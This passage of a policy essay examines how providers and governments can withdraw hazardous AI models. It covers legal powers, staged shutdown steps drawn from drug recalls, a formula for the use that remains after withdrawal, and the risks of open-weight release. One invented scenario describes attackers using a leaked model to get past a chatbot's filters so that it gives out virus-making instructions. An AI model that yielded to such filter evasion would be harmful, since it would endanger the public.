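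Legally, this was an export control aimed at some users, but its effect was a worldwide withdrawal. Italy's data protection authority had also acted indirectly in 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy until it had met the authority's demands. Both cases suggest that a government can force a hosted model offline without a law written for the purpose.

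Congress has not yet passed a law giving any agency a general power to withdraw AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state order a model off the market. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic agreed to rewrite that wording.

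Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if they find its systemic risks unacceptable. But each company judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

### From partial limits to full removal

*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues for dealing with dangers found after release, sets out measures ranging from limits on users, requests, features or applications to a full shutdown. Depending on the severity of the shutdown, a developer might take the model off the market, cut power to the servers, destroy the model and its data, or bar its return until an independent reviewer approves.

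Two invented scenarios illustrate the choice between restricting access to a model and removing it entirely. In the first, a company raises the number of requests that customers can send each hour, and people then use the model to run agents that destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in critical services, such as emergency response. In the second, attackers use another company's leaked model to find ways past a chatbot's filters, and the chatbot begins giving out instructions for making a dangerous virus. The chatbot's developer considers keeping access open for approved customers, but decides to remove it entirely because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

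Most of the work in the proposal comes before any emergency. The developer decides who can order a shutdown and what would trigger it, arranges fallbacks for customers who can't do without the model, and writes the possibility of sudden restrictions into contracts. Some limits would start automatically, because an automated system can do harm before a committee can meet. The remaining steps are monitoring, the response itself and a review afterwards.

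The Fable 5 case showed that a provider can restrict some users only if it knows who they are. The government had asked for a restriction on certain users, but Anthropic removed the model for everyone instead of trying to sort customers by nationality, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* explains. Identifying users is especially hard when they reach the model through another company's app, as O'Brien and colleagues had noted. Developers that want to use partial limits in an emergency therefore need to collect information about their users beforehand.

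### The steps in order

No study has tested a complete procedure for withdrawing a hazardous model. Evidence from other withdrawals supports some of the steps below, and the rest depend on judgement.

The provider should first grade the hazard, because the grade determines how much disruption is worth accepting. It needs to know whether the model endangers outsiders or mainly its users, and whether it can separate the dangerous uses from the safe ones. The thresholds between grades rest on judgement alone. If one feature causes the problem, removing it may be enough. Cisapride shows the risk of leaving the separation to other people. Doctors could in principle have identified most of the patients in danger, but the 1998 warning barely changed how many of those patients got the drug. A provider that filters requests itself doesn't have to rely on others in this way, although users may find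 a way past the filter.

The provider then needs a list of every route to the model, including its own apps and endpoints, short names that point to the version, cloud resellers, fine-tuned versions and any partner that holds the weights. DukeMTMC is good evidence for including fine-tuned versions, because it stayed in use mostly through its derivatives. A provider that keeps the list up to date can start using it at once.

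The provider next blocks new customers, unless the hazard is so serious that it closes the endpoint immediately. Microsoft and Google Cloud already block new customers before some routine retirements, without breaking existing software, but nobody seems to have measured the benefit.

The evidence is strongest for the next step, restricting or stopping the endpoint. When Pennsylvania's PACE programme stopped paying for cisapride without a medical exception, nearly all recent users stopped getting it through the programme. Waiting also appears to achieve little. In Kim's data on Claude models retired with about two months' notice, developers made most of their changes after the shutdown. If the hazard allows it, the provider can keep customers who run critical services connected under close monitoring while they move to a fallback.

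Redirecting requests to a successor keeps most software running, but the successor must first be tested for the hazard that caused the withdrawal as well as for ordinary performance. British doctors replaced cisapride with domperidone, which turned out to carry a similar risk to the heart. The previous version is often the safest choice, as in OpenAI's rollback of April 2025, because the provider and its customers already know how it behaves. Customers should be able to refuse the redirection and receive an error instead, because a company that screens applications, for example, may prefer an outage to a model that reaches different decisions.

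The provider should send notice as the endpoint closes and name the hazard. When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, it mentioned only maintenance, so people with copies had no reason to stop using them. The error message can also explain the hazard, since it reaches programs whose owners never read the email. Customers of a hosted model need notice even though the shutdown ends their access, because they may still be relying on answers the model has already given. If it wrote insecure code, for example, they need to know which months of work to check. Systematic reviews that included retracted trials had the same problem, and few authors corrected their reviews after an email, so the provider should make the check as easy as it can. The evidence on whether notice works is mixed. Emails had no measurable effect on citations of retracted papers, but recalls in which the firm could contact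 nearly every buyer had much higher correction rates than recalls announced by press release.

Resellers have to withdraw a hazardous model at the same time as its developer, or customers can switch to them within minutes. All of New Zealand's mobile networks blocked the Galaxy Note 7 together, so owners couldn't avoid the block by changing networks. Amazon's Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for months after Anthropic had retired it, which was harmless for an old model but wouldn't be for a dangerous one. Vercel complied with the June government order against Fable 5, but a reseller might respond more slowly to a request from the developer. A contract requiring resellers to match an emergency shutdown would remove that doubt, but the developer has to negotiate it before anything goes wrong.

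After that, the provider should measure how much use remains. It can count requests that still arrive at the closed endpoint, ask resellers for the same figures, and search public sites for copies. It should report these results separately. Australia's official completion rate for airbags, by contrast, combined repaired cars with those whose owners had never responded. The provider should also monitor the successor for the original hazard, because counting requests to the old model would not reveal it.

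Finally, the provider has to decide what to do with the weights. Keeping them under restricted access lets investigators find out what went wrong, test whether a successor has the same flaw, and compare suspicious models with the original. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its released models would make this possible. Destroying them, which O'Brien and colleagues include among the options, would make it impossible to steal them or bring the model back later. For most hazards, it seems better to preserve the weights and let named researchers study them on the provider's own computers, with no copies allowed out. If stolen weights could help someone cause mass casualties, deletion deserves serious consideration. This step rests on judgement alone. Cisapride's limited-access programme is a precedent for controlled supply, but it existed to treat patients, and few of its results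 are public.

### A worked example

The formula for remaining use, (1 − k)(1 − r × m × a), shows which efforts reduce use the most. As before, *k* is the share under control, and r × m × a is the share of the other users who stop because of the notice. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose that 1,000 applications use a hazardous model equally. The provider controls 70% of this use through its own API. Notice reaches 40% of the users outside its control, 80% of those recognise that it applies to them, and 62.5% of those stop, so r × m × a = 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.2. Then:

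**remaining use = (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.24**

After the shutdown, 240 applications still use the model. If the provider doubles the reach of its notice to 80%, r × m × a rises to 0.4 and the remaining share falls to 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. If it instead persuades cloud resellers that carry another 25% of use to close their endpoints, it controls 95% of use and the remaining share falls to 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. In this example, a few agreements with resellers reduce the remaining use far more than doubling the reach of the notice.

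The notice period adds exposure before any of this takes effect. The table shows application-days of use in the first 90 days after the announcement, assuming for simplicity that nobody stops until the shutdown date.

| Arrangement | Use left after shutdown | 60 days' notice | 7 days' notice | No notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% control | 24% | 67,200 | 26,920 | 21,600 |
| 70% control, double reach | 18% | 65,400 | 21,940 | 16,200 |
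| 95% control | 4% | 61,200 | 10,320 | 3,600 |

The top figure in the 60-day column, for example, is 60 × 1,000 + 30 × 240. The notice period accounts for 60,000 application-days, so raising control from 70% to 95% reduces the total by only 9%. With seven days' notice, the same improvement reduces it by 62%. A provider with nearly complete control therefore loses most of the benefit if it waits two months.

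In practice, some customers would leave before the 60 days ended. If use fell steadily to 86% by then, roughly as the figures for retired Claude models suggest, each total in that column would be 4,200 lower, which hardly changes the comparison. Counting over a longer period changes it more. With 70% control, the 240 remaining applications add another 60,000 application-days in 250 days, so over several years the copies outside the provider's control would do more harm than even a long notice period.

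Equal use is the least realistic assumption. If the last 4% includes the people who want the model *because* it is dangerous, harm will fall by much less than 96%.

### Objections to a fast shutdown

A sudden shutdown can hurt people who depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that it could lead to deaths in some industries, and they expect the problem to grow as companies build models into more of their work. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days, before many others had come to rely on them. More people are likely to depend on a model that has been in use for two years. That is a good reason to prepare fallbacks and exempt a few critical customers, but a weak reason to give everybody 60 days. The concern is stronger for people who are emotionally attached to a chatbot, since no technical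 fallback replaces a relationship. They need a clear explanation and information about where to find support, which the provider can give without keeping the model running.

Users may also move to something worse. Some people who lost cisapride took metoclopramide, which has serious side effects of its own, and people who lose a hosted model may turn to an open one that nobody monitors. Anthropic's complaint about GPT-5.5 raises a related problem, which is that if several models have the same dangerous ability, withdrawing one inconveniences its customers and may leave the hazard almost unchanged. A provider can make users less likely to switch to something worse by offering a good successor. Dealing with a hazard that several models share requires coordination between companies, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest emergency meetings at which competitors and regulators decide whether other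 models must be withdrawn too.

The alarm may also be false. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *H* the harm that an immediate stop would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that the stop itself would cause. Stopping at once makes sense if:

**p × H > C**

Suppose a real hazard would injure 50 people during a two-month notice period, and an abrupt shutdown would injure two. If there is a 10% chance that the hazard is real, waiting would injure an expected five people, so the provider should shut the model down immediately. At 2%, the expected number is one, and a partial limit would be better while staff investigate. A provider can therefore be right to shut down a model that later turns out to be safe. Unlike an injury, a shutdown can also be reversed, and Anthropic reversed its shutdown of Fable 5 after 19 days. But the comparison depends on honest estimates, and a company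 that loses money during downtime has a reason to understate the probability of a hazard.

Governments have their own reasons to misuse the power. The June order drew a wave of criticism, according to Digital Journal's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026). Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the Commerce Department never explained the restrictions, which came after the Pentagon flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The order may have been justified, but without published reasons outsiders can't tell whether it was a safety measure or pressure on a company that has fallen out with officials.

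Anthropic's draft would guard against this by requiring the government to convince a court first. But its threshold seems too high for many real hazards. The 80 deaths reported among cisapride users by the end of 1999 were spread over more than six years. A model that caused harm at that rate would probably not count as an imminent catastrophic risk. It might be better to let a regulator suspend a model for a few days on written grounds. The suspension would end unless a court extended it, and the court could consider gradual harm as well as catastrophe. No country seems to have tried this with AI models, so the right length of suspension and standard of proof are open questions.

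### Why open release has to be judged beforehand

Almost every step above depends on control, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. If *k* is zero and notice works as well as in the example, 80% of use continues after the withdrawal. People who downloaded the model to do harm have no reason to respond, and copies posted elsewhere can supply new users.

Suppose a developer discovers a serious hazard six months after release. If it hosts the model and controls all use, it can limit exposure to those six months. If it has published the weights and 80% of use continues, exposure over the five years after release equals 6 + 0.8 × 54 = 49.2 months of full use, about eight times as much. The gap will be smaller if people gradually switch to newer models, but someone who wants the hazardous ability may keep the old one.

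Developers should therefore apply a stricter test for the same hazard before an open release than before a hosted one. They should fine-tune the model themselves to see whether its safeguards survive, and consider what others could do with it using better tools than today's. O'Brien and colleagues point out that new tools and techniques can make a model more capable after its release, sometimes much faster than a developer could train a new one.

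Hosting a model for several months before publishing its weights would give some hazards time to appear while the developer can still stop them. Researchers and small companies would have to wait for the benefits of open weights, which is a real drawback when the model is harmless. Still, the developer can publish the weights later, but can't take them back once people have downloaded them.
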